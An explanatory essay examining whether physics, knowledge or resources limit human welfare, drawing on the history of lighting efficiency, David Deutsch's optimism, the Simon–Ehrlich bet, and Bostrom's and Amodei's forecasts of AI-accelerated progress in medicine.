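# Whether physics, knowledge or resources set the limits on human welfare, and how good the future could be

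## What counts as a limit on welfare

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Disease, ageing, pain and poverty lower it for nearly everyone at some point, and for many people most of the time. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how much of this loss is unavoidable. Some hold that the laws of nature require almost none of it, so people who knew enough could cure disease, stop ageing and end poverty. Others expect that slow experiments, scarce energy, bad institutions or people's desire for things only some of them can have would still limit welfare. The dispute has become more pressing because AI companies now aim to build systems that would do research better than any human team, and one of the main reasons they give is the prospect of much longer and better lives.

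*Engineering Utopia*, a chapter of an online book about machine superintelligence, makes the optimistic claim that "pain is not a law of physics." It attributes pain to human biology and to ignorance about how to modify it, and treats ageing and death the same way. It says our present limits come from our intelligence and from the resources we can use at our level of intelligence. This combines lack of knowledge with lack of resources, though either can occur without the other.

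How high welfare could go also depends on what it consists of, and philosophers have three main answers. Hedonists say it consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. Their ceiling for a life is the greatest total of good feeling a mind could have, which depends on how long the life lasts and on what nervous systems, or anything else that can feel, are able to feel. On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. This ceiling is unusual because someone can reach it by wanting less and fall below it by acquiring a new ambition. Objective list theories name several goods, typically knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, that improve a life whether or not the person wants them. Each good has its own ceiling, and setting a ceiling for the whole life requires a rule for weighing the goods against each other.

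The theories disagree about extreme cases but mostly agree about ordinary improvements. A machine that supplied constant bliss might bring a life close to the hedonist's maximum while leaving it without most of the goods on the objective list. For practical purposes, welfare divides well enough into health, experience (what life feels like from the inside) and material wellbeing. All three theories give some weight to each, for different reasons.

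### Physics, knowledge and resources

A *physical limit* follows from the laws of nature, whatever anyone knows or owns. For example, no signal can travel faster than light. A *knowledge limit* exists only because nobody yet knows how to pass it. Until 1922, children with type 1 diabetes soon died because doctors didn't know how to extract usable insulin from the pancreases of cattle and pigs. A *resource limit* exists when someone knows the method but doesn't have enough energy, materials, equipment, labour or time to carry it out. Some diabetics still die today because they can't get insulin, even though people know how to make it.

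*Superintelligence*, which might remove knowledge limits, means an AI system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, across nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes a superintelligence that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The report adds that such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation would limit it too.

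*Technological maturity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a state in which a civilisation's control over nature is close to the maximum possible. A world could have superintelligent machines for some time before it reached technological maturity, since people or machines would still have to build the factories. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines that superintelligence has arrived safely and people have used it well, and asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world" where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

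### Artificial light as a worked example

Light after dark is a modest part of material wellbeing, but people have measured its efficiency and price over several centuries, and physicists can calculate how far it could still improve.

Engineers measure a lamp's output in lumens, which weight the power it emits by the sensitivity of the human eye, and its efficiency in lumens per watt (lm/W). Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which draws on work by the economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, reports that British candles improved from about 0.03 lm/W in 1700 to 0.08 in 1900. Murphy's *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light* (2013) gives about 15 lm/W for an incandescent bulb. The bulb's filament glows because it is hot, and at 2,800 kelvin only 6% of its radiation is visible. LEDs avoid most of that waste. *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities*, a report by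 Pattison, Hansen and colleagues for the U.S. Department of Energy, gives 81 lm/W for a typical household LED bulb, and a page from the manufacturer Philips, *Real Pros help their customers realize ultra energy savings*, lists a bulb rated at 210.

The physical maximum follows from the conservation of energy and the nature of the eye. A lamp that turned every watt of power into green light at 555 nanometres, where the eye is most sensitive, would give 683 lm/W. The same watt at any other wavelength looks dimmer; as the red beam of a helium-neon laser it gives only 160. For a lamp that emits a mixture of wavelengths, the figure is 683 times a weighted average:

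η = 683 × ∫ y(λ) B(λ) dλ

Here B(λ) is the share of the emitted power at wavelength λ, and y(λ) is the eye's sensitivity at that wavelength, on a scale from 0 to 1. White light must contain some red and some blue, where y is low, so its maximum efficacy is below 683 lumens per watt.

The maximum efficiency of white light depends on how good the white has to be. Murphy calculated that a spectrum shaped roughly like the eye's sensitivity curve would reach 488 lumens per watt (lm/W), but it would look distinctly green. A smooth spectrum, trimmed at both ends as far as acceptable colour allows, reaches about 310 lm/W for daylight-coloured light and 370 for warmer light. A precise blend of a few pure colours reaches higher values. Murphy cites an earlier calculation of 408 lm/W for four wavelengths, and Pattison and colleagues put the maximum for a lossless white source with reasonable colour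 at about 414. In practice, they expect about 250 lm/W from the dominant design, in which a blue LED excites a phosphor, and perhaps 330 from a mixture of coloured LEDs.

| Source of light | Lumens per watt | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Candle, Britain, 1700 | 0.03 | Our World in Data |
| Candle, Britain, 1900 | 0.08 | Our World in Data |
| Incandescent bulb | 15 | Murphy |
| Typical household LED bulb | 81 | Pattison and colleagues |
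| Highly efficient LED bulb | 210 | Philips |
| Maximum for white, smooth spectrum | about 310–370 | Murphy |
| Maximum for white, lossless source | about 414 | Pattison and colleagues |
| Maximum for green at 555 nm | 683 | Murphy |

The LED bulb rated at 210 lm/W is about 7,500 times as efficient as the candle of 1700, a gain of nearly thirteen doublings. The maximum for white light is slightly less than one doubling higher. The comparison slightly overstates the bulb's advantage, because a power station that burns fuel loses part of the energy before it reaches the socket. The laws of physics were the same in 1700, and the elements that go into an LED were already in the ground and the air. People lacked the understanding of electricity and semiconductors, and the industry that grew out of it.

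The economist William Nordhaus measured how far the price of light has fallen. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts that in the mid-1990s he burned 9 kilograms of wood in front of a light meter, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp. He expressed the price in hours of work to avoid comparing currencies across millennia. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood yielded 1,000 lumen-hours, as much as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By 1900, sixty hours of labour paid for ten days of continuous light from a carbon-filament bulb. By 1920 it paid for more than five months, by 1990 for ten years, and with the compact fluorescent bulbs of a couple of years later, for 52 years. The price had fallen by a factor of about 500,000 since the wood fire.

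Better lamps account for most of that fall in the price of light. Human Progress, a think-tank website that relays Nordhaus's efficiency figures, gives 0.00235 lm/W for an open fire and about 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb, a ratio of roughly 29,000. Dividing the fall in price by the gain in efficiency leaves a factor of about 17, which mainly reflects how much more energy an hour's work will buy. Whether to credit that remainder to knowledge or to resources is partly a matter of convention, since the extra energy required both coal and the inventions to extract it. British money prices show a smaller fall. Our World in Data puts a million lumen-hours at around £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in the prices of 2000. That series starts from a later and better technology than a wood fire, and it does not count the rise in hourly earnings.

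More efficient lamps can't make light much cheaper than it is now. Even a perfect white lamp would use half the electricity of the best bulbs, so another thousandfold fall in the price of a lumen would have to come from cheaper energy. Manufacturers are already close to the efficiency limit. LightNOW (2025), a trade blog, reported one company's claim of a streetlight at 250 lm/W and noted that the claim still needed independent verification.

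Limited knowledge accounts for some of the remaining room for improvement. Green and amber LEDs are still inefficient, so colour-mixed white lamps lag behind the phosphor design despite their higher potential. Engineers already know how to close the gap between the typical bulb at 81 and the best at 210, but cost and competing demands on the design keep it open. Pattison and colleagues explain that makers save money by putting fewer LEDs in a lamp and driving each one harder, which wastes power as heat. A presentation published by the U.S. Department of Energy (2022) lists what designers give up to reach 210, including dimming and the highest grade of colour rendering.

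Lighting is close to its physical ceiling only if lumens are what people want. Pattison and colleagues report that well under 1% of the light a fitting produces reaches an occupant's eye. For someone who cares about seeing the page, a system that sent light only where it was useful could in principle save far more energy than a perfect lamp. A physical limit therefore always applies to a particular description of what people want, and a looser description can leave much more room for improvement. Welfare is a looser description still. The 500,000-fold fall in the price of light has not made anyone 500,000 times better off, because a person who can already read all evening gains almost nothing from a second bulb.

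### Four questions that the debate runs together

When someone says that ageing or poverty "can" be overcome, they may be answering any of these:

1. Does physics permit the improvement?
2. Can anyone find a method?
3. Can they find it soon?
4. Can people make it and distribute it with the resources there are?

Answering no to the first question settles the matter, but each yes still leaves the next question open.

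Physics may permit improvements that nobody can find. A person could type in the 256-bit key to a well-designed cipher within a few minutes, but unless the cipher has a flaw, searching for that key would occupy every computer on Earth for far longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, some improvements to welfare might require an arrangement of molecules that is physically possible but that nobody could feasibly identify. Nobody knows how common such cases are. The history of lighting is encouraging, but it is the history of a success, and there are no comparable price series for things that were never invented.

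Even if people will eventually find a method, they may take decades to find it. Pattison and colleagues know of no fundamental obstacle to further progress in LEDs, yet they projected that colour-mixed devices would improve from 138 lm/W in 2020 to 336 lm/W only by 2050. Such delays matter to someone who is eighty and ill, who might live to use a cure found in five years but not one found in fifty.

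Welfare is also limited by the resources needed to make things and get them to people. Electric light is well over a century old, but Our World in Data notes that the poorest people can still afford little or no light at night. They were once limited by knowledge and are now limited by resources. New knowledge may still be the best remedy, since a cheaper lamp or solar panel makes the same income go further, which is why optimists tend to see resource limits as knowledge limits. They are sometimes right, but a cheaper method has to exist before it can help, and when a lamp is already near its maximum physical efficiency, that method has to come from something other than the lamp.

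Much of the disagreement about how good life could become is over which of these questions is hardest. Those who stress energy and heat think that physics will set a limit sooner than optimists expect, or that resources will run short first. Writers who stress clinical trials, laboratory equipment and regulation usually grant that physics permits a great deal, but doubt that it will come soon. *Engineering Utopia* predicts that superintelligence will answer the questions of both method and speed, and that atomic-scale manufacturing will answer the question of supply. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded, and write that even AI far beyond the human level might not be able to cure ageing. Goods such as rank, whose value lies in having more than others, fit none of the four questions well, because not everyone can come first however much anyone knows. The physicist David Deutsch argues that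 anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge, which would make finding the method the only question that matters in the long run.

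## The view that only knowledge separates us from what physics allows

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing at the University of Oxford, sets out this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Nobody can yet build a simple fusion reactor, for example, but physicists are confident that no law of physics rules one out, so Deutsch concludes that we lack only the knowledge to build one. He makes the same claim about disease, ageing and war.

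### The argument in steps

A physical transformation, in this argument, is any change from one state of matter to another, such as sand into a microchip or a sick person into a healthy one. Deutsch says that either the laws of physics forbid a transformation or people can achieve it, "given the right knowledge" (quoted in Eliason, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*). *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012), which tries to rebuild physics around this dichotomy, sets out the reasoning in more detail.

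Deutsch calls a transformation possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it and how well that thing could stay able to perform it again. If a possible transformation never happens, it may be because nobody happened to try, or because people lack the knowledge or wealth, which Deutsch calls a parochial obstacle. The only other explanation would be an obstacle that remained whatever anyone learned. Such an obstacle would be a regularity in nature, which people could test by trying to overcome it, and Deutsch holds that a regularity of this kind would express a law of nature. That law would forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption that it was possible. So the right knowledge could achieve any transformation that the laws permit.

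Getting from physics to welfare requires another premise. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of the same book, Deutsch claims that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge", and says this assumes that the limits physics sets are not necessarily evils. For example, nobody can predict future discoveries, but this doesn't stop progress. A sick person is a physical object, and Deutsch says no law of physics rules out turning that object into the same person in good health. He considers ageing the same general type of problem.

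Deutsch makes one exception, for brain damage that has destroyed the information that made up the patient's personality. No later discovery could bring that person back. The same presumably goes for almost everyone who has already died, so physics does forbid repairing some very great evils. Deutsch can answer that someone with enough knowledge could have prevented the loss. He says people always fail because they "did not know enough, in time".

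### How much the wording concedes

Deutsch applies his dichotomy to every transformation "in a given time with given resources or under any other conditions", which makes the claim weaker than it first appears. Physics may allow a country's hospitals to eliminate a disease within fifty years but not allow one doctor to do it within a week.

His paper has an example with numbers. Someone wants to turn a mass *m* of hydrogen into a mass *M* of gold, using energy of at most *E*. Relativity makes this impossible when

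E < (M − m)c²

where *c* is the speed of light. Each kilogram of gold beyond the mass of the hydrogen therefore takes at least 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 25 terawatt-hours, and Deutsch presumes that no real device could come close to that minimum. A person with less energy can't make the gold, however much they know. In this way a resource limit turns into a physical limit as soon as someone fixes the resources. For a patient with a certain income and two years to live, a cure may be impossible in exactly Deutsch's sense.

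His conclusion that every evil can be overcome in the long run therefore depends on people having more time and more resources later. He expects this because he thinks wealth consists mainly of knowledge. He defines wealth as the set of transformations that someone could carry out without learning anything new, so oil in the ground adds nothing to the wealth of people who don't know how to use it. He accepts that wealth has also depended on having enough installations like mines and power stations. He argues that this would change with a universal constructor, a programmable machine that could perform any possible transformation, though nobody has built one.

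The phrase "given the right knowledge" also leaves out the work of discovery. Deutsch distinguishes performing a task from its "pharaonic" version, which includes gathering the resources and building the machine. The name refers to the pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks. Deutsch says that whether the pharaonic version is possible depends partly on local conditions. Patients need the pharaonic version of a cure, because someone has to build the factory before anyone can take the drug.

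### Julian Simon and the price of metals

The economist Julian Simon called human ingenuity the ultimate resource. He argued that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to find more, use less or switch to a substitute until the price comes down again. In *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, Deutsch (2007) likewise attributes success to human effort and creativity, never to natural resources. He objects to forecasts of overpopulation because forecasters can calculate what an extra person will consume but cannot know what that person will discover.

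Simon's main opponent was the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary, compares that forecast with what followed. The world's population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion, calories available per person rose by more than a third from their 1960s level, and life expectancy rose from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023.

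In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet on their prices, on terms described in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they staked $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price was lower. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by over 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly.

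Accounts of the bet disagree about how far prices fell. Reason says more than 50%, while Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* says 36%. The prices of the individual metals fit the lower figure better. The accounts probably differ because Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices had risen by about 58% over the decade, so his cheque was worth roughly $365 in 1980 dollars.

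Simon's victory depended a good deal on which decade the bet covered. *Was Julian Simon just lucky* (2021) describes a study by the economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, who examined all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and concluded that Simon was lucky. *Betting planet revisited* (2011) reports a calculation by the fund manager Jeremy Grantham that Ehrlich would have won if the two had settled the bet in 2011. Kirchner extended the comparison to 2024 in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*.

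| Period of the bet | Result, in prices adjusted for inflation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | Simon wins on all five metals | Our World in Data |
| Each decade since 1900 | Each man wins about half the time | Our World in Data |
| 1980–2011 | Ehrlich wins on the five together | *Betting planet revisited* |
| 1980–2024 | Simon wins on three, Ehrlich on copper and chromium | Kirchner |
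| 1900–2024 | Simon wins on copper and nickel, Ehrlich on three | Kirchner |

Kirchner adds that Simon would clearly have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900. He attributes the later reversal largely to China's demand for metals in the 2000s and the war in Ukraine. Ten years is too short a test because prices respond to booms, wars and recessions as well as to scarcity. In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski (2022) treat the bet as a short sale, in which Simon sold Ehrlich's metals hoping their price would drop. They question whether his profit is evidence about innovation.

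Long-run production and prices support Simon better than the bet does. Our World in Data reports that the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel, at prices that have changed little overall. Miners used up the richest and most accessible ores first, so without better methods these metals should have become much more expensive. Knowledge seems to have roughly kept pace with depletion for over a century. This doesn't show that it always will, and metals are an easy case because people can recycle them and often substitute one for another.

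### Objections to the dichotomy

**The view is close to a tautology.** If a law of nature is whatever no knowledge can overcome, then every transformation is by definition either forbidden by such a law or achievable. That would be true even in a universe where nobody could live past forty. Deutsch's best reply is that real laws are general and explanatory, and don't mention human purposes. In his 2007 essay he writes that physics contains no "anthropocentric spite" that would let people improve their lives only so far. He also denies that laws are just summaries of what happens. The fact that nobody has lived to 150 is therefore not a law, and anyone who says that nobody ever could has to explain what would prevent it.

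This is a good answer to people who take a long record of failure as proof of impossibility, but it doesn't show that any particular cure is possible. Deutsch counts emergent laws, which govern large collections of particles, among the laws of nature, and biology might have undiscovered ones. He also concedes that physics in its usual form can't establish that a task is possible until someone has designed a device to perform it. He hopes that constructor theory will supply principles that can do so without a design, but the theory is unfinished. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) still describes it as an aim to identify which parts of quantum information theory hold under any laws of motion.

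**The knowledge may be too hard to find.** A cure could be like a cipher key, easy to use but practically impossible to find by searching. Deutsch answers with a story about a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. The prisoner might never manage it, but he might escape, devise a convincing conjuring trick or persuade the king to change the law. Someone who wants to end an evil can usually try many approaches and needs only one to work. If twenty independent approaches each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 64%.

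The calculation fails if the approaches share an obstacle, as twenty drugs might if they all depended on the same mistaken theory of a disease. It also doesn't predict when an approach will succeed. A reader commenting on *Book Review*, a discussion of Deutsch's book, complained that his reasoning would remain valid if half the world died tomorrow, as long as the survivors could rebuild. Another reader called this a gross misreading. Deutsch does care about such losses, but the dichotomy can't be used to estimate how many people will die before someone finds the answer.

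**Some knowledge depends on observations that nobody can make.** Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, points out that science depends on many contingent facts that people have to observe, sometimes over long periods. Robots could collect data faster, but he doubts that anyone could remove every such bottleneck. Other evidence is permanently lost, like the information in a decayed brain. Deutsch would reply that people guess explanations and use observations to choose between them, rather than deriving theories from observations. A good explanation can therefore apply far beyond what anyone has seen. For example, astronomers know what distant stars are made of without visiting them.

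If physics prevents the decisive observation, the dichotomy survives, but only because the improvement that needed the observation then counts as forbidden by physics. It is uncertain how many improvements this would affect. Diseases are a hopeful case, since doctors who miss something in one patient can usually look for it in the next. The objection is stronger for events that happen only once, and for effects that develop slowly in people, where the evidence may arrive too late for those who needed it.

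**The known laws may be incomplete.** Deutsch thinks they are, and told Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that he doesn't believe in a final theory of physics. His dichotomy refers to the true laws, whatever they turn out to be. New physics can also expand or shrink what we think is possible. Thermodynamics ruled out perpetual motion and relativity ruled out signals faster than light, while nuclear physics revealed a source of energy that hardly anyone had suspected.

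The same uncertainty applies to the growth of knowledge. Deutsch states flatly in his book that this growth has no fundamental limits. In Naval's interview *David Deutsch* (2023), he said more cautiously that nobody can know whether a "brick wall" lies ahead. He argued that people still shouldn't plan around such a wall, because without an explanation of it they have no more reason to expect it in one place than in another. This is sensible advice about what to attempt, but the lack of a reason to expect a particular wall is weak evidence that no wall exists, and the claim that all evils are soluble can be true only if there isn't one.

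### Why the view does not need superintelligence

Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone could understand. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch says that if our brains lack speed or memory, we can add both with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. He regards the other possibility, that some things would remain inexplicable to us whatever tools we had, as an appeal to the supernatural. He guesses that every true AI would be a person, and so a universal explainer like us.

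If Deutsch is right, people with good enough computers could eventually discover anything a superintelligence could. The superintelligence could still be much faster, which matters given Deutsch's own qualification about time. Genewein and colleagues compare their imagined superintelligence with large teams of experts. That is a difference in the amount of thinking, which fits Deutsch's view.

Some readers of the same discussion reject the premise. One argues that finite memory and speed limit which theories a mind can entertain, so a large enough difference in memory and speed becomes a difference in kind. Another says that a person who follows a vast calculation step by step may not understand the result, and that the understanding would belong to the person and machine together. Deutsch's defenders answer that people can build more memory whenever they need it. The dispute may matter less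 for welfare than it seems, because patients can benefit from a cure that no single person understands. It does affect whether people could check a machine's discoveries for themselves.

### Why Deutsch rejects utopia

Deutsch thinks that every evil is soluble but that the world will never be perfect, because "our values and our objectives can continue to improve indefinitely". Each solution reveals new problems, and he told Horgan that people would go on finding them even after eliminating everything that troubles them today. He regards a state without problems as a state without creative thought, which he equates with death.

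Bostrom asks what people would do in a solved world. Deutsch would deny that a world could stay solved, since its inhabitants would come to want better things than the ones they had perfected. His position requires objective progress in moral knowledge, which he believes occurs. If values only change, later generations will want different things without being any closer to what is good. Even endless progress might not raise welfare without limit, because the improvements could shrink fast enough that their total stayed below a fixed ceiling.

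## The view that superintelligence would supply the missing knowledge

Deutsch's argument leaves open how soon people will find the knowledge they lack. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could supply nearly all of it, perhaps within a short time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

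### What Bostrom expects at technological maturity

In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom said that *Deep Utopia* sets aside the problems of getting AI systems to do what people want, stopping people from misusing them, and treating digital minds properly.

In the earlier *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom writes as a future being who advises people today to defeat the causes of early death and to direct their greatest effort against ageing. In *Deep Utopia*, he adds tiny robots that would keep people's bodies fit while they slept, an example the philosopher Matthew Hammerton cites in his review. Bostrom also describes a substitute for pain, in which a film of sensors, too thin to see or feel, would cover the skin. When the film detected a hot plate, it would contract the muscles and pull the hand away.

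Bostrom expects enormous material wealth because machines would do almost everything better and more cheaply than people. A review of his book *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with robots so cheap that anyone could get a 500-storey palace just by asking for it.

The most radical capability is what Bostrom calls autopotency, which the newsletter *New Book Summary* explains as the ability to modify ourselves and our own internal states. People could learn a language or a skill without studying, by having an AI system edit their brains, and they could set their own mood. The writer Calum Chace points out that they could use this power to escape the despair of feeling useless. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing" in such a world, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could sample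 what would be available. He would combine pleasure with richer experiences, such as appreciating beauty or understanding a truth. Autopotency matters a great deal for the ceiling on welfare because people who could choose how they felt would no longer need good fortune to feel well.

Bostrom doesn't think any of this strictly requires superintelligence. He told Clearer Thinking that people with unlimited time could write a separate program for each intellectual task in the economy and reach most or almost all of the same capabilities. Building one AI system that can learn every task, including research, looks much easier, so he regards that as the realistic route. Machines that took over research would speed up invention in every field, including the design of better machines, and Bostrom thinks a solved world might follow not long afterwards.

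This is a reasonable argument about which route is easiest, but it gives little idea of how long that route would take. Bostrom mostly takes the capabilities as given, while Amodei says much more about speed.

### The system Amodei assumes

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "artificial general intelligence". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing staff, and it can work alone on tasks that last weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment remotely. Its owners can run millions of copies, which work separately or as a team, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but could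 also take much longer.

One copy of this system would not count as a superintelligence, because it would not outperform large groups of experts. A million copies working together at ten times human speed might count as one, since they would do as much thinking as ten million people if they didn't duplicate each other's work. Even then, each copy would be only somewhat more intelligent than the best humans, so Amodei's forecast starts from a weaker system than the one Bostrom has in mind.

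Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, which makes him a better guide to these fields than most people who forecast AI, though he presents his predictions as guesses. He also runs a company that sells AI, and he acknowledges that such companies can sound like propagandists when they describe its benefits.

### Five factors that limit intelligence

Amodei rejects both the view that superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the view that a shortage of data or the slowness of society already limits progress so tightly that better thinking would add very little. He suggests asking how much more could be achieved with more intelligence and everything else unchanged, much as economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from extra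 pilots, and a laboratory waiting for mice to age gains little from cleverer staff.

He lists five factors that could make extra intelligence less useful.

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Building hardware and dealing with people also take time. A project such as curing a cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
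- **Data.** Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. In biology the trouble is more often quality. A survey of the proteins in a tissue may not reveal which type of cell each protein came from.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so that small errors grow exponentially and a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Human metabolism is hard to predict because so many of its parts affect each other.
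- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow many improvements down. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI system would respect these constraints even where they are inefficient. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work.
- **Physical laws.** Erasing a bit of information, for example, takes a minimum amount of energy.

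Amodei treats only the physical laws as absolute. He expects the other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first, until it finds ways around them. Researchers could learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. They could build an instrument to collect the missing data, or improve how clinical trials are run. He also thinks good tools can make complexity matter less, because someone who can change one gene precisely doesn't have to predict everything the cell will do.

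Each of these workarounds also takes time. A dish of cells can replace an animal test only after researchers have checked that it predicts results in animals or people, and that check depends on the slow experiments the cells are meant to replace. Amodei allows for this when he distinguishes the short run from the long run. His long-run claim is more plausible than his forecast of five to ten years, which requires many of these workarounds to become available early.

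### Discoveries that could have come sooner

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, better microscopes, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He believes that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, and that most other medical progress would follow.

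Amodei's main example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists now use to edit the genes of living organisms. He says biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. If the facts were available and nobody made the connection, biologists lacked the insight rather than the data or equipment.

He gives other reasons to believe that intelligence is the scarce input. The same few researchers often make several of the big discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many successful projects were cheap or began as afterthoughts, so money can't have been decisive. The scientific community also neglected some promising ideas, such as mRNA vaccines, for years. Finally, he thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so a large workforce could pursue many at once.

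Amodei also cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle. AlphaFold outperformed decades of careful modelling by humans. But it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it also shows how much AI can depend on data that people have already collected.

### A century of biology in ten years

A tenfold increase in the rate of discovery would give 50 years of progress in five years, or 100 in ten. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He expects it to make nearly all natural infectious diseases reliably preventable and treatable, cure most genetic diseases and prevent Alzheimer's. He also suggests people might live to about 150, though he notes nobody could confirm this within ten years. He expects neuroscience to cure most mental illness, and he thinks ordinary people could spend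 more of their lives feeling inspired, compassionate or at peace.

He says that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades, so human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. He then suggests that AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. So compressing a century of progress at the current rate into less time would not be enough to reach 95%.

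Clinical trials are an obvious obstacle to this timetable. Amodei replies that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, since only a large study can detect a small benefit. Very effective treatments move faster. COVID vaccines were approved in nine months, and he thinks about two months would have been enough. If an effective drug takes about a year from start to finish, researchers could make several successive attempts within a decade.

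He is less confident about the rest of society. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. Even if income per person grew by 20% a year, it would rise from his starting figure of $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only the ten-year figure is close to China's level of roughly $13,000. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy.

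### A chain of ten experiments

Suppose a team has to run ten experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. For each experiment, the team spends ten months thinking, which includes analysing the last result and designing the next test. It then waits two months for cells or animals to respond. The project takes 120 months, or ten years.

An AI system that thinks a hundred times as fast needs only 0.1 months of thinking per experiment, or about three days. It still has to wait two months each time, so the ten experiments take 21 months. The project as a whole becomes 5.7 times as fast. In general,

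speed-up = (t + w) / (t/s + w)

where *t* is the thinking time per experiment, *w* is the waiting time and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes. However large *s* is, the speed-up stays below 1 + t/w, which is 6 in this example.

| Change | Experiments | Thinking for each (months) | Waiting for each (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 10 | 10 | 2 | 120 | 1 |
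| Thinking 100 times as fast | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Thinking takes no time | 10 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 100 times as fast, half the waiting | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 100 times as fast, half the experiments | 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 100 times as fast, half of both | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.5 | 21.8 |

Making thinking a hundred times faster can make a project ten times faster only if waiting took up no more than about 9% of the original time. In much of medicine the share is probably higher, because animal experiments can take months and human studies years. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on AI systems finding ways to run fewer or faster experiments. He expects them to do both, by choosing better experiments, learning more from each result and developing faster ways to test treatments.

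The example also explains why he doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one. Thinking a hundred times faster would achieve that only if research involved no waiting. Researchers would also have to get many things right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new laboratory equipment.

Amodei is nevertheless open to the idea that AI could produce 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. The two positions are consistent because a hundred laboratories could run separate chains at the same time and produce a hundred answers in 21 months, though none would finish sooner. They would also need a hundred times as many animals, instruments and technicians as one laboratory, and somebody would first have to pay for the laboratories and build them.

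### Whether Amodei expects too little

Some readers of the essay objected that Amodei's imagined system stops at about the level of the best humans, although he gives no reason why AI should stop improving there. Much more capable systems might multiply the world's energy supply, design far better computers or learn to build things atom by atom. Any of these could remove an obstacle that looks fixed today. The same readers asked why general-purpose tools would transform biology but not the way people run experiments. One suggested that humanlike robots alone might speed up experimental work tenfold.

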